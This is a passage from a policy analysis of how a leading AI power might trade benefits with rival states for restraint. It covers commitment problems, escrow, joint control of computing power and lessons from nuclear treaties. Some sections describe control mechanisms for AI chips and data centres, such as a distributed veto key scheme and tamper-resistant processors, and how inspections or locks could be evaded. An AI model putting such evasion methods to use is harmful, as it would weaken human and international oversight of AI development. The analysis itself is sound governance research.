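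An offer can also change the balance of power between the recipient and a third country. Access to a strong cyber-defence model may make a small ally much stronger than its neighbour, but no stronger relative to the United States. The neighbour may then demand the same model or seek help from another AI power. The distinction between benefits and power is therefore less useful when several states are involved.

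The balance of power also depends on what the recipient gives up. If a rival closes its frontier programme in exchange for supervised model access, the access may shift little power, but closing the programme shifts a great deal towards the leader. The leader may therefore need to share some power to keep the balance roughly where it was.

### What a rival would demand

Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing the most advanced AI. Once China had stopped, the United States could withdraw the benefits and keep full control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little in return.

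Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a very rapid advance in AI, the first project to build superintelligence could perhaps automate almost the entire economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a similar system. It might give power back by sharing the weights, but only if it chose to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, but a government that considered it even 10% likely could reasonably reject money or model access as compensation for the risk.

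The argument is weaker if both sides stop, because neither can then gain power over the other by continuing. Even so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make the United States and China the first members of the council that governs its proposed halt. The draft's stated reason is that no such agreement would work without both countries. China would share control over the rules but would not receive American AI.

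A state that is far behind may still accept benefits alone, as in Stafford and Trager's model, and extreme danger could have a similar effect. Bostrom suggests that if racing clearly carried a very high risk of human extinction, even a great power might slow down and rely on a project in which it owned shares. China in late 2026 meets neither condition, because its best models are close to the American frontier and the two governments do not agree on how dangerous the race is. Countries without frontier programmes have less to give up, so money, access or protection may be enough for most of them.

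If the leader has to share power, a veto is safer than model weights, because weights would give the rival the means to build something more dangerous, while a veto only lets it stop the leader. Bostrom describes a way to divide such a veto among several countries as protection against an American seizure of the company. Each country would use a secret digital key to send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, no country could stop the data centres alone, but any six could do so together. If a rival insisted on its own veto, the minimum would have to be nine, which would give every other country a veto as well.

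A country with a veto could use it to demand concessions on unrelated matters. The leader could reduce this risk by limiting the veto to a few decisions, such as whether to train a model above a set size. A rival afraid of domination might accept that limit if the veto still covered the decisions that could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

### What open models leave scarce

The value of offering model access depends on how far free models lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days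 behind.

Other measurements show a wider gap. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of roughly four to six months when the test data are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

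Even so, the gap rules out much of what a leader might offer. By Raschka's measure, a free model can already match one from the generation before the newest, so sharing older generations, as Justen suggests, would now persuade few governments to limit their AI programmes. Price is no obstacle to using the alternatives either, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for its model as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

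Early access to the newest models remains scarce, but its value depends on how the models are used. A three-month delay makes little difference to a farm advice service. In cyber defence, the same delay may give an attacker with the newer model enough time to find weaknesses that the defender's model misses. Early access would also be worth more if AI began to improve much faster, because models released three months apart would then differ more in ability.

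Some abilities may remain scarce even when general models are free. Moonshot held back part of Kimi's hacking ability, and the US government at first limited who could use Mythos 5. A government might value such a model highly for protecting its own networks. But these abilities are also the most dangerous to share, so the leader would have to limit access to a few supervised teams.

Free weights also do not include the chips needed to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, storing them takes about three terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip has, and serving a whole country takes many copies. Computing power therefore remains valuable even to a state that is satisfied with an open-weight model. Money, protection and votes also keep their value, because open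 weights cannot replace them.

Open-weight models push the leader towards offers that cost more or shift more power. The United States cannot make ordinary model access scarce on its own while Chinese companies give similar models away. If both countries joined an agreement, they could restrict new releases and reserve access for other states that signed. Restricting releases would give those states a much stronger reason to join, but it would also take away something they now get for free.

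### Dependence on the supplier

Recipient states have reason to be wary of these bargains. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that what leaders call sharing may turn out to be dependence. They expect the United States and China to use AI benefits to compete for influence, much as governments use foreign aid, and poorer countries to face pressure to choose between them. Earlier promises offer little encouragement. For example, countries that supplied genetic resources for research have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products.

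Dependence can grow even if the original offer was fair. A government might start by using a foreign model to translate documents and later rely on it to run its tax office and hospitals. Dennis and colleagues warn that the supplier could then threaten to end access unless the government adopted policies unrelated to AI safety.

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shocked the technology industry, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. It made this danger more concrete by showing that users in friendly countries could lose access without having broken any agreement.

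Open-weight models reduce both this danger and the value of the leader's offer, because a country that lost American access could switch to a model a few months behind if it had the chips and engineers to run it. It could prepare by keeping a second model ready and regularly testing important services on it. The agreement could help by banning exclusive contracts, guaranteeing notice before access ended, and letting the recipient adapt what it received to local needs. Restrictive intellectual property terms often prevented such adaptation in technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, according to Dennis and colleagues.

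Recipients can also bargain for better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, OpenAI's second-largest market, which might use that position to demand both frontier models and the means to develop its own. Smaller countries could negotiate as a regional group. A leader that wants restraint may find it easier to supply the models than the means to build them, because those means would give India the ability that the agreement was supposed to limit. The leader could still help India adapt models to its languages, run them in Indian data centres and test them for safety.

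Each of these safeguards also weakens the penalty for cheating. In the earlier ten-state example, a state that cheated secretly gained 2.5 and risked losing a benefit worth 3. If a backup model preserved 1 of those 3, a state that was caught would lose only 2, and cheating would leave it better off even if inspectors always discovered it. The leader would have to raise the value of the benefit to restore the deterrent.

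A better safeguard would let the supplier end access for cheating but not for unrelated reasons. The agreement could list the violations that justify ending access and let a panel chosen by both sides decide whether one had occurred. Until the panel ruled, the supplier could suspend the most dangerous functions but would have to keep hospitals and other essential services running.

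## Whether promises to share can be believed

A panel can rule that a supplier has broken its promise, but it cannot make a powerful state resume supplies. Whether that state resumes them depends on what other states can do in response, such as cutting off trade or restarting their own AI programmes. If the leader grows so strong that these responses no longer hurt it, it has little reason to keep its word. A laggard that expects this may turn down a deal that both sides would like, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

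### Why states turn down good bargains

War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is that states hide how strong they are and how willing they are to fight, in order to get better terms. But bargains can also fail when nobody hides anything, because one side will later have a reason to break the terms.

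Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often keep people honest, but they cannot help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. A laggard that expects the leader to overpower it permanently has the same problem, because it could not retaliate if the leader broke a promise to share.

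A shift in power can have this effect even if nobody plans an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military strength. Russia could have promised to respect Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pressed for more, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fear of having to accept a worse peace later made Germany more willing to risk war, although Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

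Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could secure by force. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, but sabotaging a rival's data centres might destroy only 5%, and the formula then gives a limit of about five points. Sabotage would rarely settle a contest as completely as war does in Powell's model, so that figure is probably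 too low.

In an AI bargain, the leader is the rising state, and the laggard speeds up the shift in power by giving up its own programme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The same problems can have a milder result, in which a state refuses to sign an agreement.

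### A promise that fails in its seventh year

Suppose the leader promises the laggard benefits worth 3 a year for 20 years if it closes its most advanced AI programme. The laggard values the programme at 30, so the promised total of 60 looks generous. Each year, the leader compares the 3 it would save by withholding the benefits with the penalty other states would impose for doing so. The penalty starts at 8.5 and falls by 1 each year, as AI makes the leader richer, less dependent on trade and harder to threaten.

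| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for withholding | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Level payments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Withheld |
| Early payments | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | None due |

With level payments, the leader keeps its promise for six years. In the seventh, the penalty for stopping is smaller than the payment, so the leader stops. The laggard has received 18 for giving up a programme worth 30, and by then it is too far behind to start again. If the laggard foresees this, it refuses the deal at the start. The leader then loses too, because it faces a race it would have paid to avoid. Even if the leader's promise is sincere, the laggard has to consider what a future government will want to do.

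Harsher penalties keep the payments going for longer. Adding 2 to the penalty in every year extends them to eight years, but the laggard's total of 24 is still too little to make the deal worth accepting. Adding 5 extends them to 11 years, and the total of 33 is enough. However, other states would have to be willing to impose such penalties, even though doing so may hurt them too.

The leader could instead pay more in the early years, while the penalty is still high. The early payments in the table also add up to 33, and each is smaller than that year's penalty, so the leader has a reason to make every payment. A smaller promise paid early can therefore be worth more to the laggard than a larger one paid later.

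### If the laggard races in secret

The leader also has to trust the laggard. Suppose the laggard secretly restarts its programme, which needs four years to succeed, and that success would be worth 40. If inspectors find the programme before then, the laggard loses future benefits worth 20. With a 20% chance of discovery each year, the programme has a 41% chance of finishing unnoticed. Cheating then brings an expected gain of about 16 and an expected loss of about 12, so the laggard is better off cheating. If inspectors raise the yearly chance of discovery to 40%, the expected gain falls to about 5 and the expected loss rises to about 17, which is enough to deter the laggard.

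Faster AI research would make the same inspectors less effective. If new tools cut the project to two years, a 40% yearly chance of discovery would leave it a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. The expected gain would be about 14 and the expected loss about 13, so the laggard would again do better by cheating. Inspectors would have to work faster as AI improved to keep deterring it.

The laggard might also steal the leader's model instead of building its own. This could take much less time and would not require a training run that inspectors might notice. The leader therefore needs good computer security as well as inspections.

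### How much freedom a lead could buy

*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that the usual ways of making promises believable may stop working late in AI development. New weapons, enormous wealth or protection from nuclear attack could give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could break almost any commitment and ignore other states' objections and penalties. Other states may refuse to make deals if they expect such a lead, even if they are wrong.

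A state that fears domination needs much more assurance than one that fears only missed payments. In the example with level payments, the laggard receives 18 if the leader breaks out in the seventh year and 60 if it never does, so the deal is worth accepting as long as the laggard puts the chance of a breakout below 71%. If the laggard would also lose a further 60 in a breakout, because the leader would dominate any rival without an advanced programme, the limit falls to 29%.

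*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, contains differing views on how great these dangers are. In one chapter, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, the attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because the rival could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country or send them by undersea drone. Fearon points to North Korea, whose small arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous despite the United States' enormous economic and military superiority.

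If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard such as China has less reason to fear the worst outcome, and its limit in the example is closer to 71% than to 29%. But nuclear weapons protect only the interests a state would risk nuclear war over. China could hardly make a believable nuclear threat over slower model access or a missed payment, so the leader might still stop sharing. A laggard with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector could lose both its benefits and its independence.

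Governments may not share Fearon's confidence. In the same collection, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, and Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Evidence that nuclear deterrence will last could therefore make a benefit-sharing deal easier to reach.

### Which remedies would last

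Most ways of making a promise to share credible give the leader more to lose by breaking it, so they work only while the leader still has something to fear. Others divide the sources of power between the two sides or physically restrict what their computers can do. These can last longer, but they have to be in place before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.

| Remedy | If the leader stops sharing | If the laggard races in secret | Under a decisive strategic advantage |
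|---|---|---|---|
| Small reversible steps | Limit the laggard's loss | Limit the leader's loss | Fail if the laggard cannot restart in time |
| Payment in advance | Leaves the laggard with what it has received | Leaves it with less to lose | Helps only if the leader cannot take the benefits back |
| Escrow | Compensates the laggard | Lets the leader recover its deposit | Fails if the leader can seize the deposit or make it worthless |
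| Treaty ratification | Raises the political cost | Does little by itself | Fails |
| Joint control of computing power | Makes it harder for the leader to pull ahead | Leaves fewer chips for secret work | May prevent the advantage but cannot undo it |
| Hardware-enforced limits | Slow the leader's escape | Slow secret training | Last until the leader has enough unrestricted chips |
| Inspection | Warns the laggard | Makes discovery more likely | Reveals violations that nobody can punish |

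**Small reversible steps.** *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt an advanced AI programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke the agreement. This protects China only if it can restart the programme quickly. After a three-year halt, the programme's engineers may have left and its methods may be out of date, even if its data centres still work.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the state with more territory is more likely to win a war. If each small transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. They settle into a rough balance if territory helps only a little in war, but if it helps a lot, the weaker state may keep making small concessions until it disappears.

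War can still break out if a small transfer suddenly changes the odds of winning, such as when one state gains the far side of a mountain range. Powell finds that a tiny jump in the odds does not cause war if war always destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is 20%, a jump of 25 percentage points guarantees war between sufficiently patient states. For AI, this favours sharing things that the leader can deliver gradually, such as money or computing time. Model weights are more like the mountain range, because a single transfer gives the recipient the model's full capability. Small steps would also offer little protection if a sudden breakthrough gave the leader a decisive advantage between steps.

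Delivering benefits early protects the laggard if the leader later breaks its promise, but it also gives the laggard less reason to stay honest. In the four-year cheating example, a 40% yearly chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating when the laggard still had benefits worth 20 to lose. If only 5 remains, its expected loss from cheating falls to about 4, less than its expected gain of 5. The leader would then need better inspections or another penalty.

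An escrow account can protect both sides. The leader deposits money with a third party, which releases it to the laggard on schedule as long as the laggard keeps the agreement. In the earlier example, the leader would reliably make six payments of 3. A deposit of 15 could cover five more payments, bringing the total to 33. If the laggard cheated, the leader would get back whatever remained of the deposit.

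The deposit must be out of the leader's reach, and it must keep its value. Cash might buy little in an economy the leader's AI had transformed, and a bank might give in to pressure from a dominant state. Chips or power plants in the laggard's own country would be harder to take back, but the laggard could use them to race.

**Treaty ratification.** Ratifying a treaty commits a state more publicly than a leader's verbal promise and shows that the promise has support beyond the current government. It can also provide the domestic law and funding that sharing requires. But a later government can still leave, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had ratified and which limited missile defences. Ratification helps most against ordinary changes of policy, and much less against a large shift in power.

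**Joint control of computing power.** States can also bargain over power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a model in which rapid shifts in power would otherwise cause war. In the model, states never fight if they can divide the sources of their future strength as well as the disputed territory, however large the shift would have been. The rising state gives up enough strength that it will have no reason to break the agreement later. The paper's historical examples include demilitarised zones and the European Coal and Steel Community, through which states pooled resources.

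For AI, the most obvious resource to divide is computing power. Suppose the leader has 80 units and the laggard has 20. The leader moves 60 of its units into jointly run data centres, half in each country. If the agreement collapses and each state seizes the machines on its own soil, each ends up with 50. If all the joint data centres were in the leader's country, seizing them would restore its original 80.

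The even split removes most of the leader's reason to seize the machines, but it also requires the leader to give up a four-to-one advantage, so this is power-sharing on a large scale. The leader might still be ahead if it had better research methods. Chadefaux also finds that third parties and domestic politics can prevent such bargains. For example, the United States might refuse to give up computing power if this would let a third country overtake it. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that the sources of power have no other use, but hospitals and businesses also use AI chips.

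**Hardware-enforced limits.** *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a tamper-resistant security processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what a chip had been doing and block uses that an agreement forbade, so a promise would depend less on the leader's future intentions.

Rival states would first have to trust the processor. They could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or require two processors, one from each side, to agree before a chip could run. According to the report, it would be acceptable for this duplication to raise security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Suspicion would be reasonable, given speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Physical defences may be even harder to check than software.

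States would also have to watch the factories, track chips from production to the data centre, and register powerful chips without the processor. The report suggests testing one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. This would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Such tests could help uncover a large secret cluster, but not the theft of a powerful model, which might take only one compromised device.

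The report mostly assumes that the threat of retaliation will deter tampering if inspectors can detect it, but this fails once a state no longer fears retaliation. The chips might still disable themselves if tampered with, which would force the leader to find a way around the locks or build new chips. If that took two years and the laggard could restart its programme in one, the delay would be valuable. AI that helped the leader break the locks or build chips faster would shorten the delay.

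Verification has to cover the leader's promises as well as the laggard's. The laggard can easily check whether a payment or shipment has arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the leader has provided the model it promised or kept a better one secret, and whether the leader is close to a decisive advantage. An early warning would let the laggard restart its programme while it still had a chance of catching up.

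In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe explain that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. Civilian and military AI often use the same technology, so thorough inspections could expose a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI easier to distinguish. A ban on training above a set size could avoid part of the problem, because inspectors could measure computing power without asking what each model was for. Inspectors would still have to find hidden data centres, and the size limit would become less reliable as training methods became more efficient.

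### Agreements in simulated AI races

No state has yet had to keep a promise to share AI's benefits with a decisive advantage within reach, but people have played out the situation in games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the United States, China and AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Thirty-eight games had four to 20 players, usually eight to 12, and five conference games had 20 to 60, which suggests roughly 400 to 750 players in total.

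Teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research resources chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when teams had put more effort into verification. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games, and in quite a few, the side that was behind attacked to stop its rival from finishing first.

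Changes of government also damaged agreements. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the new American team often abandoned the previous strategy, and other teams stopped trusting its commitments. This may partly reflect how the players, who came mainly from Europe and North America, imagined a Republican president would behave. The pattern still illustrates why a partner might want ratification or payment in advance.

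The games are weak evidence of how often real states would cheat. The secret question reminded players that they could cheat, and they had little to lose by cheating near the end of a game. The same three people designed the game, ran it and reported the results, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and relatively wealthy, and many already worked on AI or were training to do so. The study also does not count agreements to share benefits or compare their success with that of other agreements.

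Its conclusions about benefit-sharing are instead the facilitators' own reflections. They came to believe that good outcomes often require rival states to guarantee each other's autonomy before radically transformative AI arrives. For example, they imagine China promising that, if it develops the technology first, it will still let Western states build their own. They argue that to make this promise believable, the two sides would need to work together on technical safeguards and check that China had built them into its systems. This would require unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive technology either side has.

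## What earlier treaties show

Governments have traded benefits for binding commitments since the 1950s, and four of these trades are similar enough to compare with a bargain over AI. Nearly every state joined the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. Rich countries refused the first terms for mining the deep seabed, and a working arrangement for sharing flu viruses has been hard to extend to other diseases.

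| Agreement | Benefit | Commitment in return | Could outsiders get the benefit anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Civilian nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons, with inspections | Often at first, rarely after the 1970s |
| Montreal Protocol, as amended in 1990 | Money to replace ozone-damaging chemicals | Phasing those chemicals out | No |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Mining revenue and technology for poorer states | Recognition of mining rights and free passage for ships | Yes, in the case of free passage |
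| Influenza framework, 2011 | Vaccines and money for poorer states | Prompt sharing of virus samples | Partly |

### Nuclear help before the treaty

The United States at first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. In 1946 it proposed that a United Nations agency control research on nuclear explosives and inspect other countries, with no state able to veto an inspection. The United States would not give up its own weapons until inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union, as Bunn explains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. The Soviet Union, which was already seeking a bomb, rejected the plan. Congress then passed a secrecy law that effectively banned the release of sensitive data, even on industrial uses, according to the Arms Control Association.

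President Eisenhower reversed this policy in 1953 with the Atoms for Peace programme. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for research, medicine and electricity, and they would promise to use the help only for peaceful purposes. At first, American planners also hoped that the Soviet Union would compete with them in peaceful exports instead of building an arsenal large enough to destroy most big American cities, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021).

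Countries that received nuclear equipment promised not to misuse it, but most remained free to build a bomb with other equipment. Even this narrow promise was hard to enforce. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974, and described the explosion as peaceful. An AI agreement that covered only the chips or models the leader had supplied would have the same two weaknesses.

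### How peaceful use entered the treaty

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. According to a case study that accompanies Stafford and Trager's model, many other governments objected that the draft would permanently divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some of these governments mattered a great deal because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that their countries could build a bomb within ten years. They worried that signing would hurt their economies and security, and insisted on guaranteed access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

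The superpowers began revising the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Negotiators added two articles on sharing the benefits of nuclear energy, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The states with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but without a deadline.

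Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in this history. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because several states were close to building a bomb, and most of those states accepted the deal because they were not too close. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, and only nine have. But those figures alone don't show that shared technology is why the others have not, because many of them also had a nuclear-armed ally.

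### Did the technology buy signatures?

In a 2014 article, Swango denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some states that never joined. Miller (2015) summarises Swango's view as being that the superpowers mainly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany and India. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to persuading everyone else to accept the treaty. They quote Swango's own account, in which non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies said they could not join an unequal system without getting something in return.

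Both sides may be right, because the superpowers' fears explain why they wanted a treaty, while the other states' demands explain why it contains Article IV. But a promise that helps negotiators agree on a text may still give an individual state little reason to sign it. Early on, a country could buy reactors without joining, as India did until its 1974 test. West Germany did join, but it also depended on American troops for its defence, so its decision is weak evidence of how much access to nuclear technology mattered.

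Some writers doubt that states needed an extra benefit to sign the treaty. *Fighting Proliferation* argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons reduces the danger of accidental war and the risk that a small nuclear power will draw larger ones into a conflict. On this view, states with and without the bomb both benefit, so neither group owes the other anything. This explains why states might want the treaty to exist, but not why each would join, since a state could benefit from other states' restraint while remaining free to build weapons itself. The history *Into the bargain* traces the treaty to several causes, including alliances, domestic politics, decolonisation and the Vietnam War. Because these causes operated together, the negotiating record cannot show how many states would have signed without Article IV.

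Better evidence comes from the years after India's test, when most major suppliers began requiring customers to join non-proliferation agreements. Case studies in *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2020) show that this requirement persuaded states to join. Japan, Indonesia and Egypt, for example, had all signed the treaty by 1970 but ratified it only between 1976 and 1981, partly to get technology from Western suppliers. In 1978, the United States began requiring inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which the main exporters coordinate their rules, adopted the same condition in 1992.

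Exclusion therefore seems to have turned a general promise into an incentive, but exclusion works less well when suppliers compete. By 2020 Egypt was buying nuclear technology from Russia and China without having accepted the strictest form of inspection.

### Studies that link aid to weapons

Technology that persuades states to sign a treaty may later help them build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

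Fuhrmann's study also found that joining the treaty made states less likely to start a weapons programme, as Stafford and Trager point out, so its other finding does not mean that the treaty failed. A state that receives help because it has joined may become more capable of building a bomb but less likely to try. Which effect is larger depends on the state and the technology it receives.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines a much narrower kind of help, called sensitive aid. Aid counts as sensitive only if a state received weapon designs, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or help building plants that could make such material. The definition excludes ordinary power reactors, research reactors and scientific exchanges. The main analysis covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimates how sensitive aid changed their yearly risk of acquiring a bomb, after allowing for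 wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

Sensitive nuclear aid raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times its previous level. The increase was more than 1,200% when Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries, and 338% among states that already had a weapons programme. These figures are imprecise because only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive aid. Based on the published margin of error, the multiple in the main analysis could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 28.

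The case histories make the result more convincing. When China gave Pakistan equipment for enriching uranium in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working and passed on practical knowledge that Pakistan would otherwise have had to gain by trial and error. French help turned Israel from a country with a small research reactor into a nuclear power in less than ten years. By the time American intelligence understood the programme, the United States had few ways left to stop it. The nearest equivalents of such help in AI are model weights and training in frontier research methods.

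Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections and helps countries use nuclear technology. They found that states receiving the agency's technical help with making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This suggests that an organisation can add to a danger it is supposed to prevent. However, governments that want a bomb have a reason to seek this kind of help, so the aid may partly reflect an existing ambition.

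### Why reactors seem less dangerous

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asks whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had built or begun building power reactors by 2009 without ever pursuing a bomb. Of the countries that did pursue one, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

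The yearly figures for 1954 to 2000 are fragile. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, compared with 0.25% for those without one. If the first group also includes countries still building their first reactor, the comparison reverses, to 0.51% against 0.20%. Over 40 years, those rates would mean an 18% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 8%. But Miller's percentages are based on only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in this wider group. One of the four is Iran, which had stopped building its reactor when it began to seek a bomb.

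Miller finds that, after allowing for wealth and industry, having a reactor built or under construction raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, a result that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven. Of the states that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without them. These are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

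Miller argues that energy programmes make a bomb easier to build but expose a country to more pressure. Foreign companies and inspectors visit its facilities, so secret work is easier to discover. Reactors also need fuel, and a country that breaks its promise can lose its supply. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had working energy programmes. By contrast, Israel, Iraq and North Korea all hid important parts of their weapons programmes without a civilian energy programme as cover. In 1983 American intelligence underestimated Iraq partly because it expected Iraq to need a foreign reactor first.

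Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counts agreements while Miller counts reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Together with Kroenig's results, their studies suggest that the riskiest help to give is knowledge and equipment that the recipient can use alone. Help that depends on continuing supplies from abroad carries less risk. For AI, this favours giving access to hosted models over sharing weights, although a hosted model, unlike reactor fuel, may help its user build a rival model.

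Kroenig's data also support offering protection. In the main analysis, states that had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state had an 83% lower yearly risk of acquiring a bomb. The estimate is imprecise, and among states that already had weapons programmes it is smaller and not statistically significant. It still suggests that some states gave up the bomb because an ally would defend them, regardless of what nuclear technology they received.

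### Deals with states that held out

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but concealed its reactors from the IAEA for years. In 1994 it agreed to freeze the programme that produced plutonium. In return, a consortium led by the United States would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and supply fuel oil in the meantime. The consortium began the main construction only in 2002 and stopped a year later, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. According to Kroenig, Pakistan began helping North Korea with enrichment in 1997. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

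The deal froze North Korea's plutonium programme for about eight years. But the benefit was slow to arrive, North Korea could easily reverse its commitment, and inspections did not cover everything it might do. If an AI leader promised a laggard large data centres in eight years' time, the laggard would have a similar reason to keep a second programme in reserve.

India did better by waiting. It never joined the treaty, and after its 1974 nuclear test the United States cut off nuclear exports to India and pressed other suppliers to do the same. India tested more weapons in 1998. President Bush nevertheless promised in 2005 to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the group's 1992 rule, and Russia then completed an agreement to supply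 four more reactors, the Arms Control Association reported. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its nuclear weapons.

The United States wanted a stronger partnership with India for reasons well beyond nuclear policy. Any members-only benefit has this problem, because the state that controls it may later want something else from an outsider. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get civilian nuclear technology could see that India had obtained both.

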